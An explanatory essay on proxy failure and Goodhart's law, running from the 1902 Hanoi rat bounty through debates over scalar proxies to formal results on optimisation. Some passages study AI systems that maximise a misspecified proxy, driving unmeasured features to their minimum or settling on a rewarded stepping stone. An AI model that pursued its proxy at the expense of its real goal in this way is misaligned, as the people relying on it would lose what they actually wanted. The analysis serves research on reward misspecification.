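# Single-number proxies and the analysis of proxy failure

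## Proxies, goals and what it means for a proxy to be one number

A proxy is something people measure, reward or ask for in place of a goal they cannot observe directly. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and universities use citation counts as a proxy for good research. Proxy failure occurs when a proxy diverges from its goal, and it often gets worse once people pursue the proxy in earnest. Economists, biologists, education researchers and computer scientists have all described this pattern, mostly under different names. One dispute is whether a proxy has to be a single number, or whether a rule of thumb, a spoken request or a set of separate measures can fail in the same way.

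### The Hanoi rat bounty

In 1902 the French colonial authorities in Hanoi feared an outbreak of bubonic plague. Brown rats had arrived by ship and rail from China, where plague was spreading, and they thrived in the sewers the French had built in the 1890s, where they had food and no predators. The historian Michael Vann describes the anti-rat measures that followed, which included a payment of about a cent for every rat tail. From April to July the city reported thousands of kills a day, regularly around 15,000 and once more than 20,000. Then a health official saw a live rat without a tail. Residents were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats to breed. Investigators also found rat farms in the suburbs and a smuggling network that covered Tonkin (northern Vietnam). The authorities called off the hunt, and plague still reached the city, killing hundreds.

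In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), Vann explains that officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, so they accepted tails, which were easier to handle, as proof of death.

Some details of the Hanoi story are uncertain. According to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, the city first hired rat-catching squads, daily kills peaked at 20,114 while they were working, and the city only later opened the bounty to everyone. If that order is right, the highest daily count consisted largely of real dead rats, and the fraud came afterwards. Drawing on a 2003 article by Vann, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) adds that people released their now worthless rats when the programme ended and that the rat population surged. Vann omits the release from his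 later summaries, including the one he gave to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, so it is less certain than the rat farms and the tailless rats.

John and colleagues analyse cases like this with four terms:

- The **regulator** is whoever or whatever rewards or selects agents in pursuit of a goal. In Hanoi it was the colonial government.
- The **goal** is the state of affairs that the regulator is trying to bring about: fewer rats.
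- An **agent** is a person, organism or other item that the regulator rewards or selects. Here the agents were the people who brought in tails.
- The **proxy** is an output or property of the agents that the regulator uses to approximate the goal: the number of tails each person delivered.

Regulators and agents don't need intentions. When peahens choose mates by their plumage, the peahens are the regulator, the peacocks are the agents, the plumage is the proxy and healthy offspring are the goal, though no peacock intends to deceive. On a social media platform, the agents can be videos, which compete for clicks. John and colleagues hold that proxy failure exists only relative to the regulator, goal and agent an analyst chooses. For the rat farmers, who were earning money, nothing had failed. An analyst could also treat keeping out plague as the goal, since that was why the government wanted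 fewer rats.

The bounty failed because there were several ways to produce a tail, and only one of them reduced the number of rats. Killing a rat left the city with one fewer, cutting off its tail and releasing it left the population unchanged, and farming rats increased the population. The city paid the same for all three, so the easiest method had the advantage whatever its effect on the number of rats. Methods that reduced the population without yielding tails, such as blocking up a burrow, earned nothing.

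The best-known name for the pattern is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article on the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, that is too strong. John and colleagues claim only that rewarding or selecting agents on an imperfect proxy creates a pressure that pushes proxy and goal apart, and that other forces can hold that pressure in check. For instance, a firm whose internal performance targets ruin its products goes bankrupt. They chose the term "proxy failure" by analogy with "market failure", which does not imply that a market has stopped working altogether.

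Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process favours options with higher proxy values, so a ten-cent bounty exerts more of it than a one-cent bounty. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy still rises while the goal falls. Vann told Saigoneer that Hanoi reached this stage, with the city's money increasing the number of rats. That is plausible given the farms, but hard to check because, as John and colleagues point out, nobody can keep a running census of a city's rats, which is why the government needed a proxy.

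### Open and closed failure

A proxy can be bad before anyone exploits it, so John and colleagues distinguished two kinds of proxy failure in a later reply to their critics. In open failure, the proxy is poor for reasons outside the optimisation process. In closed failure, it becomes worse because agents, or a selection process, are optimising it.

Hanoi probably had both open and closed failure. Even without cheating, each tail recorded one death, not how many rats remained. By Saigoneer's figures, a single pair can produce 35 to 70 offspring a year, so the tail count and the rat population could have climbed together. That part of the failure was open. The tail-cutting and the farms were closed failure, because nobody had a reason to breed rats for their tails until tails had a price.

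The two kinds call for opposite remedies. If every catcher had been honest and the city had doubled the bounty, more people would have hunted rats and more rats would have died, so raising the reward on a mediocre proxy would have served the goal. After the farms had opened, doubling the bounty would have paid for more farms. A regulator that knows only that the proxy and the goal have diverged cannot tell which case it faces. It has to find out whether the gap widens as the reward goes up.

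John and colleagues apply the distinction to Szocik's criticism that quotas are a poor proxy for ending sexism and racism because they miss most of the people harmed. They answer that this is open failure. If quotas do nothing where no one applies them, the natural conclusion is to apply them more widely. A backlash against people appointed under quotas would be different, because the quotas would cause it, and stricter quotas might then do more harm.

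Whether a failure counts as open or closed can also depend on the choice of goal. Psychologists often use a test score in place of a trait that is hard to observe. If the goal is to understand the trait, a bad test is an open failure. If the goal is to communicate valid findings, the same test can be a closed failure, because competition for journal space favours scores that are easy to report over scores that are accurate. Anyone who uses this distinction to recommend relying more or less on a proxy has to say first what the goal is.

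### Five forms a proxy might take

The Hanoi proxy was a count, and therefore a number, but other proxies don't look like numbers. For example, someone who wants a good lunch in an unfamiliar town has to choose a café without tasting the food first.

- **A number:** the café's average star rating, such as 4.3.
- **A list of numbers:** one mark for the food and another for how quiet the room is.
- **A ranking:** a friend's order of the cafés from best to worst, with no marks attached.
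- **A yes/no rule:** go in if at least half the tables are full.
- **A sentence:** "Somewhere quiet, please," said to a colleague who will do the choosing.

A scalar proxy gives each option a single real number. Only the star rating does this as it stands, but some of the other forms are easy to convert. A weighted average turns the two marks into one, and "yes" and "no" can become 1 and 0. The sentence isn't easy to convert, because the colleague has to work out what the speaker wants before scoring any café against it.

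### Rankings, partial orders and utility

How much converting an ordering to one number adds or discards depends on the kind of ordering. A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of options, so that for any two cafés *x* and *y*, either *x* is at least as good as *y*, or *y* is at least as good as *x*, or both, which is a tie. It is transitive if, whenever *x* is at least as good as *y* and *y* is at least as good as *z*, *x* is at least as good as *z*. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring the Anchor to the Bell, the Bell to the Crown and the Crown to the Anchor, where every pair is compared but no café is best.

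A partial order keeps transitivity and gives up completeness, so that some pairs have no order between them. (Strictly, it also excludes ties between different options.) Lists of numbers lead to partial orders very readily. Suppose three cafés have these marks out of ten:

| Café | Food | Quiet | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Bell | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
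| Crown | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

The Anchor and the Bell each beat the Crown on both marks. Economists call this Pareto dominance, which means that one option is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one. Neither the Anchor nor the Bell dominates the other, since one has better food and the other has a quieter room. The two marks alone therefore give a partial order, with the Crown at the bottom and the other two unranked relative to each other.

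The last two columns are examples of scalarisation, which combines several measures into one number. Each column ranks all three cafés, but the Bell comes first with equal weights and the Anchor comes first when food counts for 80%. Whoever set the weights therefore decided which of the two came first.

A utility function *u* assigns a number to every option so that *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) exactly when *x* is at least as good as *y*. Any utility function yields a complete and transitive ranking, because ≥ is complete and transitive on the real numbers. Conversely, every complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options has a utility function. One such function scores each café by the number of cafés, itself included, that it is at least as good as. The best of three cafés gets 3, the next gets 2 and the worst gets 1 (tied cafés get the same score). No utility function can represent a cycle,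 because the Anchor's number would have to be larger than itself. This counting method fails for a continuum of options, where a ranking needs a further property to have a utility function.

Numbers built this way are ordinal, meaning that only their order has meaning. Replacing 3, 2 and 1 with 900, 2 and 1 changes nothing, because the ranking is the same. With cardinal numbers, the distances between them have meaning too. For example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps remain equal after conversion to Fahrenheit. The only changes that preserve cardinal information replace each number *u* with *a·u* + *b*, where *a* is greater than zero.

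Rewards can be based on either kind of number. A prize for the person who brings in the most tails depends only on the order, so the winner's margin makes no difference. The Hanoi bounty paid per tail, so the exact number mattered.

### The exchange of 2023–2024

The argument about numbers grew out of a single article and the replies to it. John and colleagues are two neuroscientists, a behavioural economist and an evolutionary biologist. By their own account, they met almost weekly for more than three years before they were confident they were talking about the same thing. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* put their article online on 26 June 2023. Oliver Braganza, its last author, explained in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023) that the journal releases an article after peer review, researchers from any discipline may then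 submit comments, and the editors select a varied set to print beside it. The journal accepted 20 comments, by 35 authors, in October 2023, and the reply from John and colleagues followed in 2024.

John and colleagues restricted proxies to numbers more firmly in their reply than in their original article. The article's glossary defines a proxy as an output or property of an agent and does not mention numbers. In the main text, they write that a proxy can "typically" take the form of a scalar, perhaps one that summarises many inputs, and that consistent decisions imply a single scalar. In the reply, after commentators had proposed other kinds of proxy, they defended outright the definition of proxies as scalars.

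John and colleagues want to limit the term "proxy" to single numbers because this connects proxy failure to the mathematics of optimisation. Burns would extend the term to heuristics, which are simple decision rules that use a few cues and ignore the rest. Ullman and Bridgers would extend it to utterances, meaning things said or written from which a listener infers what the speaker wants (an official order to bring in rat tails could be one). Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, along with Sacco, recommend using several different proxies side by side, without requiring that they agree or add up to one consistent ranking.

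## The argument for restricting proxies to single numbers

John and colleagues give four reasons for treating a proxy as a single number. The most developed is that a regulator has to choose between agents, and choosing consistently amounts to scoring every option on one scale. They made this argument in their 2023 article and defended it in their reply to the commentators, *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024). The other three reasons, which take up only a few sentences of the reply, are that single numbers let researchers use the mathematics of optimisation, that feedback seems to need a scale before it can amplify anything, and that a wider definition would be less precise.

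### From consistent choices to a number

John and colleagues describe three limits on every regulator. It often cannot observe its goal, it cannot foresee everything an agent's behaviour will lead to, and it has to choose. The first two limits explain why regulators need proxies and why those proxies are imperfect. Only the need to choose concerns numbers. A regulator that must say which of any two options is better, without contradicting itself, has to rank the options, and numbers can represent that ranking.

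Suppose a committee has one research grant to award and four applicants, Ada, Ben, Cho and Dev. It compares each of the six possible pairs. It prefers Ada to each of the others, judges Ben and Cho equally good, and prefers both to Dev. Much as with the cafés, each applicant's score is the number of applicants the committee ranks below them.

| Applicant | Ranked below | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Ben, Cho, Dev | 3 |
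| Ben | Dev | 1 |
| Cho | Dev | 1 |
| Dev | nobody | 0 |

The scores reproduce all six verdicts. The same method works for any finite set of options, as long as the ranking is complete and transitive. If *x* ranks above *y*, then by transitivity *x* ranks above everything that *y* ranks above, as well as *y* itself, so its score is higher by at least one. If *x* and *y* tie, they rank above the same options and get the same score. Because the ranking is complete, there are no other cases.

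If one verdict changes so that the committee prefers Dev to Ada, its preferences form a cycle, because it still prefers Ada to Ben and Ben to Dev. Ada's score falls to 2 and Dev's rises to 1, so Ada still outscores Dev even though the committee prefers Dev. No other scores could reproduce all six verdicts either, because no numbers can represent a cycle.

The committee had finished ranking the applicants before anyone counted, so it didn't use these numbers to reach its verdicts. The numbers are also only ordinal, so Ada's 3 doesn't mean that she is three times as good as Ben. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) note in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that the standard model of preferences records how a person ranks the alternatives, not how strongly the person feels about them.

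Ada's score of 3 also depends on who else applied. If a fifth applicant joins the list and ranks below the other four, each of their scores goes up by one. This fits awkwardly with the definition of a proxy as an output or property of an agent, such as the number of tails a rat-catcher delivers.

John and colleagues allow for both explicit and implicit numbers. The objective function in machine learning, the formula whose value a training algorithm increases, is an explicit example. Researchers have to infer implicit numbers from the choices they observe, as economists do with utility and biologists with fitness.

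The argument is mathematically sound for finite sets, but it shows only that if a regulator's choices are consistent, some number describes them. Whether a given government, market or brain does choose consistently is a factual question, and John and colleagues hedge accordingly. In the article, besides the qualifier "typically", they write that the need to choose implies a single scalar proxy only "to the degree that" consistent decisions are desirable. In the reply, the condition is instead that the system actually produces consistent decisions. It may be desirable for a ministry to judge its schools consistently, but it doesn't follow that the ministry does so, or that one number describes what it has been doing. They also accept that not every goal can take the form of a single number, and cite Kenneth Arrow's 1950 work on social welfare.

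### Why many inputs do not escape the argument

Real regulators usually consider more than one input. John and colleagues argue that the number of inputs doesn't matter, only the output on which the regulator finally acts. Their example is the Journal Impact Factor, a score for academic journals based on how often researchers cite them. They call it a complex aggregation of many inputs, but it gives each journal one figure, which universities and funders can use to rank journals.

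Aggregation doesn't remove the risk of proxy failure, because an agent that benefits from a higher total can work on whichever input raises it most easily. In the earlier café example, food counts for 80% of the average and quiet for 20%, so one extra mark for food adds four times as much as one extra mark for quiet. If the two improvements cost the same, an owner who cares only about the average will improve the food and ignore the noise.

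Similarly, a journal's editors can attract citations by publishing better research or by pressing authors to cite the journal's earlier papers. Watve, one of the commentators, observes that journals and their authors both gain when the Impact Factor rises, so neither side has much reason to stop the other from inflating it. John and colleagues add that even funding agencies may benefit from the illusion of impact.

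They concede that combining inputs can help. With more inputs, the strengths of one are more likely to make up for the weaknesses of another, so a combined score may fail less often or more slowly. They claim only that a combined score is still a proxy that agents can exploit.

The Impact Factor is a favourable example for this argument because its designers set out to produce a single figure. Many decisions don't produce one. A hiring committee might look at the Impact Factors of the journals a candidate has published in, read three letters of reference and then discuss the candidate. If the committee's decisions across many candidates are consistent, some number describes them, but there may be no such number if it gives more weight to the letters on one day and to the journals on another.

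### Dopamine, a number nobody wrote down

John and colleagues use dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, as an example of a scalar that researchers have to infer. They treat it as a proxy for value, closer to wanting something than to enjoying it, although people often describe it as a pleasure chemical. The brain has to rank possible actions at every moment because attention, time and energy are limited.

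In their account, the goal is the person's fitness or wellbeing. The agents are neural representations of actions and of things the person perceives, and these compete for the brain's limited resources. The regulator is a circuit that links the basal ganglia, the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex. When an action brings an unexpected reward, a burst of dopamine helps strengthen the connections between neurons that represent the action. The brain then gives that action higher priority in future.

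Drug addiction shows that closed failure can occur without any intention to cheat. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, whether or not they benefit the person. The brain comes to overvalue everything connected with the drug. Meanwhile its sensitivity to dopamine falls, so the person needs larger doses, and activities unrelated to the drug lose value by comparison.

The evidence that dopamine is a single number comes from other researchers. John and colleagues cite Coddington and Dudman, who in 2019 described dopamine signals as a "scalar estimate of consensus" drawn from across the brain, and Schultz, who described the signal as approximating economic utility. Ainslie, another commentator, writes that recent brain imaging has confirmed "common-currency" theories, in which competing motives are measured on one scale. But John and colleagues also call dopamine "one of" the brain's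 proxies for value, and they list the strengths of connections between neurons as proxies too. If several signals guide behaviour, showing that the brain combines them into one requires further evidence.

The grant committee's scores can be derived from its ranking by counting. The claim that dopamine works as a single scale is a hypothesis about a physical system, and experiments could show it to be wrong.

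### Access to the mathematics of optimisation

John and colleagues also prefer scalars for a practical reason. Scalars let researchers connect proxy failure to the methods that several disciplines already use to study optimisation. In mathematics, optimising means finding the option that gives some function its highest value, and "highest" has a clear meaning when each option has one number. Researchers can then ask how fast the proxy rises as the reward grows, how closely it follows the goal and at what point it stops following it.

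Economists model how large a bonus an employer should attach to a measure of performance, and they often find that the bonus should be smaller when employees can distort the measure. Computer scientists study what happens when an algorithm maximises an imperfect objective function. If both groups are studying the same kind of object, computer scientists might learn something about training algorithms from a result about bonuses.

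Scalar proxies are convenient to analyze mathematically, which is a good reason to study them but isn't evidence that all proxies are scalars. A rule of thumb or a spoken request may also fail in the same way, even if no convenient mathematics exists for it.

The two arguments also rely on different kinds of number. Consistent choice between options guarantees only an ordinal number, but much of the mathematics requires a cardinal one. Suppose the four applicants' research would be worth 3, 1, 1 and 0 on some agreed scale. The committee's scores then correlate perfectly with these values. Replacing Ada's score of 3 with 900 leaves every decision unchanged but lowers the correlation to about 0.93. A rank correlation, which uses only the order, would not change.

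John and colleagues introduce proxy failure as a fall in the correlation between the proxy and the goal. To measure that correlation for the committee, a researcher would have to use ranks or justify the distances between the scores. The Hanoi bounty doesn't have this problem, because a count of tails means something by itself.

The shared mathematics doesn't exist yet, as the 2023 article acknowledges at its end. It says that formal models of proxy failure tend to be highly specific to one field, and that nobody knows how they relate to each other or what a formal model of the general mechanism would look like. It also suggests that some of the existing models may be the wrong kind. Economists and ecologists often study equilibrium, the state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. Proxy failure may be easiest to see before a system reaches that state, for instance while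 employees are exploiting a loophole and the market has not yet punished their firm for it. Restricting proxies to numbers makes it easier to look for a general theory, but so far the benefit is mostly hoped for.

### Does amplification need a scale?

In the empirical argument, John and colleagues treat reward, competition and natural selection as versions of one feedback process that amplifies some actions or traits and inhibits others. Agents with more of the proxy receive more money, more mates or stronger neural connections. Whatever gave them more of the proxy then becomes more common, and the process repeats. If the easiest way to produce the proxy does nothing for the goal, feedback will spread that method. In the reply, they write that the scalar nature of proxies "appears to be central" to this amplification.

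One of their examples from business shows why this is plausible. Lincoln Electric paid its typists per keystroke, and typists apparently began tapping the same key repeatedly during their lunch hours. Every extra tap earned a little more, so the incentive to keep tapping never ran out.

John and colleagues extend the claim to selection by rank, where the case for a number is weaker. Some marsupials give birth to more young than the mother has teats, and newborns that fail to attach to one die. In 1920, Hartman reported watching 18 newborn opossums compete for 13 teats. John and colleagues interpret speed as the mother's proxy for quality. Newborn marsupials have exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak infant that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown evenly.

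A researcher could time the race to the teats and record each newborn's speed, but survival depends on who reaches a teat before they run out. The evolution of the forearms is still a case of selection on a proxy, so feedback can apparently work with only an order of finish.

Feedback can also change a proxy's form, not just increase its amount. John and colleagues describe an arms race in which agents find ways to exploit a proxy and the regulator responds. The result is partly escalation, meaning more of the same proxy, as when grades inflate, and partly elaboration, in which the proxy changes or new ones join it. Their examples of elaboration include the complicated shapes in a peacock's tail and schools that start to consider extracurricular activities alongside grades. Escalation is easy to describe on a single scale, but a model with one fixed number would miss elaboration because it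 changes what goes into the scale.

The word "appears" is appropriate because they report no experiment comparing feedback based on a number with feedback based on a rule or an instruction. Showing that the number itself causes the amplification would require such a comparison.

### Precision

The remaining argument is definitional. John and colleagues write that widening the concept too far would make it less precise and less clear. They had worried from the start about explaining nothing by trying to explain everything, and a term that covers every disappointing result is not very useful.

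In the same part of the reply, they reject a case from one of the commentators, Nonacs, who had suggested that animals show proxy failure when fathers have no reliable signal of which offspring are theirs. They answer that nothing has failed, because young animals may be better off without such a signal. It would help a male care for his own offspring, but it would also show him which young belong to another male, and he might kill them. This is a sensible use of a strict definition, but their reason for rejecting the case, that not signalling has an advantage, has nothing to do with numbers.

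On another point, John and colleagues did widen their definition. Proxy failure originally meant only closed failure, but when several commentators applied the term to proxies that were simply poor, John and colleagues chose to distinguish open from closed failure rather than insist on their first definition. They could have treated numbers the same way, by distinguishing scalar from non-scalar proxies and saying which results apply to which. One of the reply's headings already uses the phrase "non-scalar proxies". They refuse because they would lose the mathematics and because numbers supposedly play a role in amplification, so the argument from precision adds little to those two reasons.

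A definition can be more or less useful, but it can't show that heuristics and utterances never fail in the way numbers do. John and colleagues don't claim that it does. They discuss both proposals under the heading "Unclear cases", say they remain unsure about them, and acknowledge clear similarities to the failures they set out to explain.

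## What can be proved when the proxy is a single number

John and colleagues wanted to restrict proxies to numbers partly so that existing mathematics could be used to analyze proxy failure. Some of that mathematics already shows what happens to the things a proxy leaves out, how much value a badly aimed bonus wastes, and when picking the highest scorers stops finding the best candidates. All of these results treat the proxy as a real number, but some of the proofs use only the order in which it ranks the options.

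### What happens to features the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who can change the world only through a robot (any AI agent). The state of the world is a list of *n* features, and the person wants more of each. True value depends on all *n* features, but the proxy depends on only *k* of them and rises whenever one of those *k* rises. Resources are limited, so the features cannot all reach their maximum at once, and each feature has a minimum value.

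The robot keeps changing the state to increase the proxy toward its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the state converges, every feature omitted from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on a feature the proxy counts would then raise the proxy, so it could not yet have been at its maximum.

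Their own example is a system that recommends content online, with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. If no feature can fall below zero, a system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality gives each of them about 7.1 and the other two zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the system started with high diversity and wellbeing, and true value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two features the proxy contained.

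In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth reduces the model to two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True value is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each feature, for a true value of about 6.64.

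Starting from (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources, the robot might take this path:

| State (*x*, *y*) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 6 |
| (3.58, 3) | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| (4, 2) | 4 | 6 |
| (4.17, 1) | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The first step uses the spare resources and does some good. After that, the robot has to give up beauty to get more happiness. Giving up the first unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness, the second adds 0.17 and the third adds 0.08. The proxy rises at every step, so the robot makes all three trades.

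If the robot starts at (2, 2), it ends in the same corner, but true value rises from 4 to 4.25. True value along the way depends on the route. If the robot passes through (4, 2), true value rises to 6 and then drops to 4.25, whereas on a straight line to the corner it never falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the route, so their theorem describes where optimisation ends but not how soon true value starts to fall.

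### When losing those features does harm

Reducing a feature that the proxy omits to its minimum can be the best choice. In another of Neth's examples, the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true value is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. A unit of *y* uses as much of the resource as a unit of *x* but adds twice as much true value, so the best plan is to give up *x* entirely. Maximizing the proxy leads to the same plan.

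To rule out such cases, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for every level of true value, the states that are worth at least that much and stay within the resource limit form a closed and bounded set when the floors are ignored. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or drops true value below the chosen level. Given Compactness, they prove that maximising any incomplete proxy pushes true value below any given level, provided the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. In the two-feature example, lowering the floor of beauty to −10 would add less than 0.1 to the happiness the robot achieves and leave true value at about −5.7.

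The first of Neth's two objections concerns the proviso about floors. Compactness holds in the two-feature example, yet a robot that starts at (2, 2) improves things overall, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Compactness alone therefore doesn't explain why a proxy fails when it does.

Neth also objects that Compactness excludes any value function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we pass *x* + *y* through a sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The ranking of states stays the same, so the best state still has 3.32 of each feature and maximising *x* still leads to the corner. But every state is now worth more than 0, so the set of states worth at least 0 is unbounded and Compactness fails.

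Neth proposes two other conditions. **Minimal Balance** requires that in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. If this holds, maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best state. **Actual Balance**, which is stronger, requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that if it fell to its floor, things would be worse than they are today whatever happened to the other features. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would. For a university department that counts publications, Actual Balance holds if papers of the lowest possible significance would make its research worse than it is now, however many it published.

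| | From (3, 3) | From (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | holds | holds |
| Minimal Balance | holds | holds |
| Actual Balance | holds | fails |
| Final true value compared with the start | lower | higher |

Only Actual Balance separates the two starting points. It does so partly because it nearly assumes the conclusion. It states that losing the feature would be worse than the status quo, and the theorem about floors adds only that optimisation will lose it. Neth argues that the condition is plausible wherever an omitted feature contributes a lot to value. Whether one does depends on the particular department or economy and cannot be settled mathematically.

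### How much of the model needs numbers

Neth also works out how much each condition presupposes about true value. Compactness still holds after any change of scale that preserves cardinal information. It holds after some changes that preserve only the order, such as cubing every value, but not after others, such as the sigmoid. This is because Compactness depends on whether value can fall without limit, which a ranking alone doesn't determine. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. Actual Balance depends only on the order of the states, so someone who doubts that value comes in amounts can still accept it.

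The proxy is a real-valued function in both Neth's version and the original, but the proof that omitted features fall to their floors uses very little of that assumption. The robot's trade produces a state with more of one counted feature and no less of the others, so the new state Pareto-dominates the old one on the counted features. A regulator that scored those features separately, without weighting them, and accepted every such improvement until none remained would also drive the omitted features to their floors. Discussing remedies, Neth makes the related point that doing well on a whole set of proxies still misses whatever nobody can measure. The theorem therefore gives little support to the view that only single numbers fail in this way.

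A ranking of states by true value shows whether optimising a proxy made things better or worse, but calculating by how much requires the distances between those values. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the true value of the best feasible state minus the true value of the state the proxy leads to. In the two-feature example it is about 2.4, so measuring true value and maximising it directly would be worthwhile if the effort used up less than 2.4 units of true value. Actual proxy loss is the true value of the starting state minus that of the final state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

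Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the state changes. At (4, 2), a little more happiness uses four times as many resources as the same amount of beauty and is worth no more, so the proxy should switch to beauty. They prove that, under some further assumptions, a robot reaches the best state if its proxy always contains the features where resources add the most and the least value, and the robot leaves the other features unchanged. Neth answers that a regulator would have to measure every feature to do this, and would then hardly need a proxy. Neth finds it more plausible to stop the robot as soon as true value starts to fall, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even that can be difficult, because the harm may be delayed, or the fall may have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster.

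### Bonuses and the angle between measure and goal

Unlike the robot in this model, employees have interests of their own. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* links the two cases, and so do economists, who study both as the principal–agent problem, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it cannot fully observe.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on misaligned AI, describes writing an AI system's reward function as closely related to this problem.

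In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of an employee with several tasks. The employee divides effort between the tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, a larger bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. A teacher paid by test results, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. The best contract may therefore include only a small bonus or none.

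Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, uses a multitask model to describe performance measures by their distortion and risk. Risk comes from chance events that change the measure regardless of what the employee does. Distortion increases with the angle between two vectors, one representing how much each task adds to the goal and the other how much each task adds to the measure.

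Suppose two tasks contribute equally to the goal, so the goal's arrow is (1, 1), but the measure counts only the first task, so its arrow is (1, 0). This example leaves risk aside and assumes that efforts of *e*₁ and *e*₂ cost the employee ½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²). If the employer could reward the goal itself, the employee would put one unit of effort into each task, producing 2 units of value at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. With a bonus of *b* per unit of the measure, the employee puts *b* into the first task and nothing into the second, and the surplus is *b* − ½*b*². The best bonus is 1, which yields a surplus of ½, so half of the achievable surplus is lost.

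In this model, the share of the surplus that survives is the square of the cosine of the angle. Here the angle is 45 degrees and its cosine is about 0.71, so half the surplus survives. A measure that gave the second task half as much weight as the first, with the arrow (2, 1), would preserve 90%. The length of the arrow doesn't matter, because an employer can offset a measure that runs ten times as high by paying a tenth as much per unit.

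This calculation needs a cardinal measure because the employee responds to how much each extra unit pays. Adding a second measure with the arrow (0, 1) and paying equally for both would remove the distortion, but the employee would still receive one sum of money. That fits John and colleagues' claim that many inputs end up as one number.

The lost half is a missed opportunity rather than overoptimisation, because the second task gets no effort with or without the bonus, so output never falls as the measure rises. If the bonus goes above 1, the extra output is worth less than the effort it takes. Output falls only if the measured task takes effort away from the other one, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model, or does direct damage.

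In this setting, a small angle causes little loss, less than 1% at five degrees. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case where a slight error in the proxy is disastrous. An agent gets a large reward *M* for reaching a final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The faulty proxy also gives a small reward for being at a stepping stone on the way, and an agent that stays there averages *M*/20 per step. If each visit to the final goal takes 100 steps in all and nothing else is rewarded, going there averages only *M*/100 per step, so the agent never leaves the stepping stone.

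That proxy still gives far more reward for the final goal than for the means to it. The rewards are in the right order, but their sizes are wrong, which matters because the agent adds them up over time. Baker's employee adjusts effort gradually as the angle changes, whereas this agent switches from one plan to a completely different one.

### Choosing the highest scores

Proxies can also fail when nobody responds to them. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimisation breaks the statistical link between proxy and goal. In the regressional type, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In the extremal type, optimisation pushes the system into unfamiliar conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal type, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link,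 as when someone picks a site for its wind and then builds so many windmills that the wind changes. The adversarial type involves agents with goals of their own, like Hanoi's rat farmers.

The analysis assumes that the proxy is a single number. A footnote adds, without proof, that several metrics would behave similarly. In the simplest model, which is for the regressional type, the score is the true value plus a normally distributed error, and the regulator accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold.

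Suppose true value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Standard formulas then give these results:

| Share accepted | Average score | Average true value | Correlation among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.01% | 5.60 | 2.80 | 0.22 |

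Value and error have equal variance, so half of the chosen candidates' average score is real value at every threshold. The scores overstate how good these candidates are, but a stricter threshold still selects better ones on average. If value had four times the variance of the error, four fifths of the average score would be real value.

The last column falls even as the selection improves. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination benign. They prove that with normal distributions, the correlation among those accepted goes to zero as the threshold rises. If value varies more than error, average true value still grows without limit. This is a problem for John and colleagues, who introduced proxy failure as a fall in correlation. By that test the proxy in the table is failing, but a regulator who wants good candidates still has reason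 to keep raising the threshold.

### Errors with heavy tails

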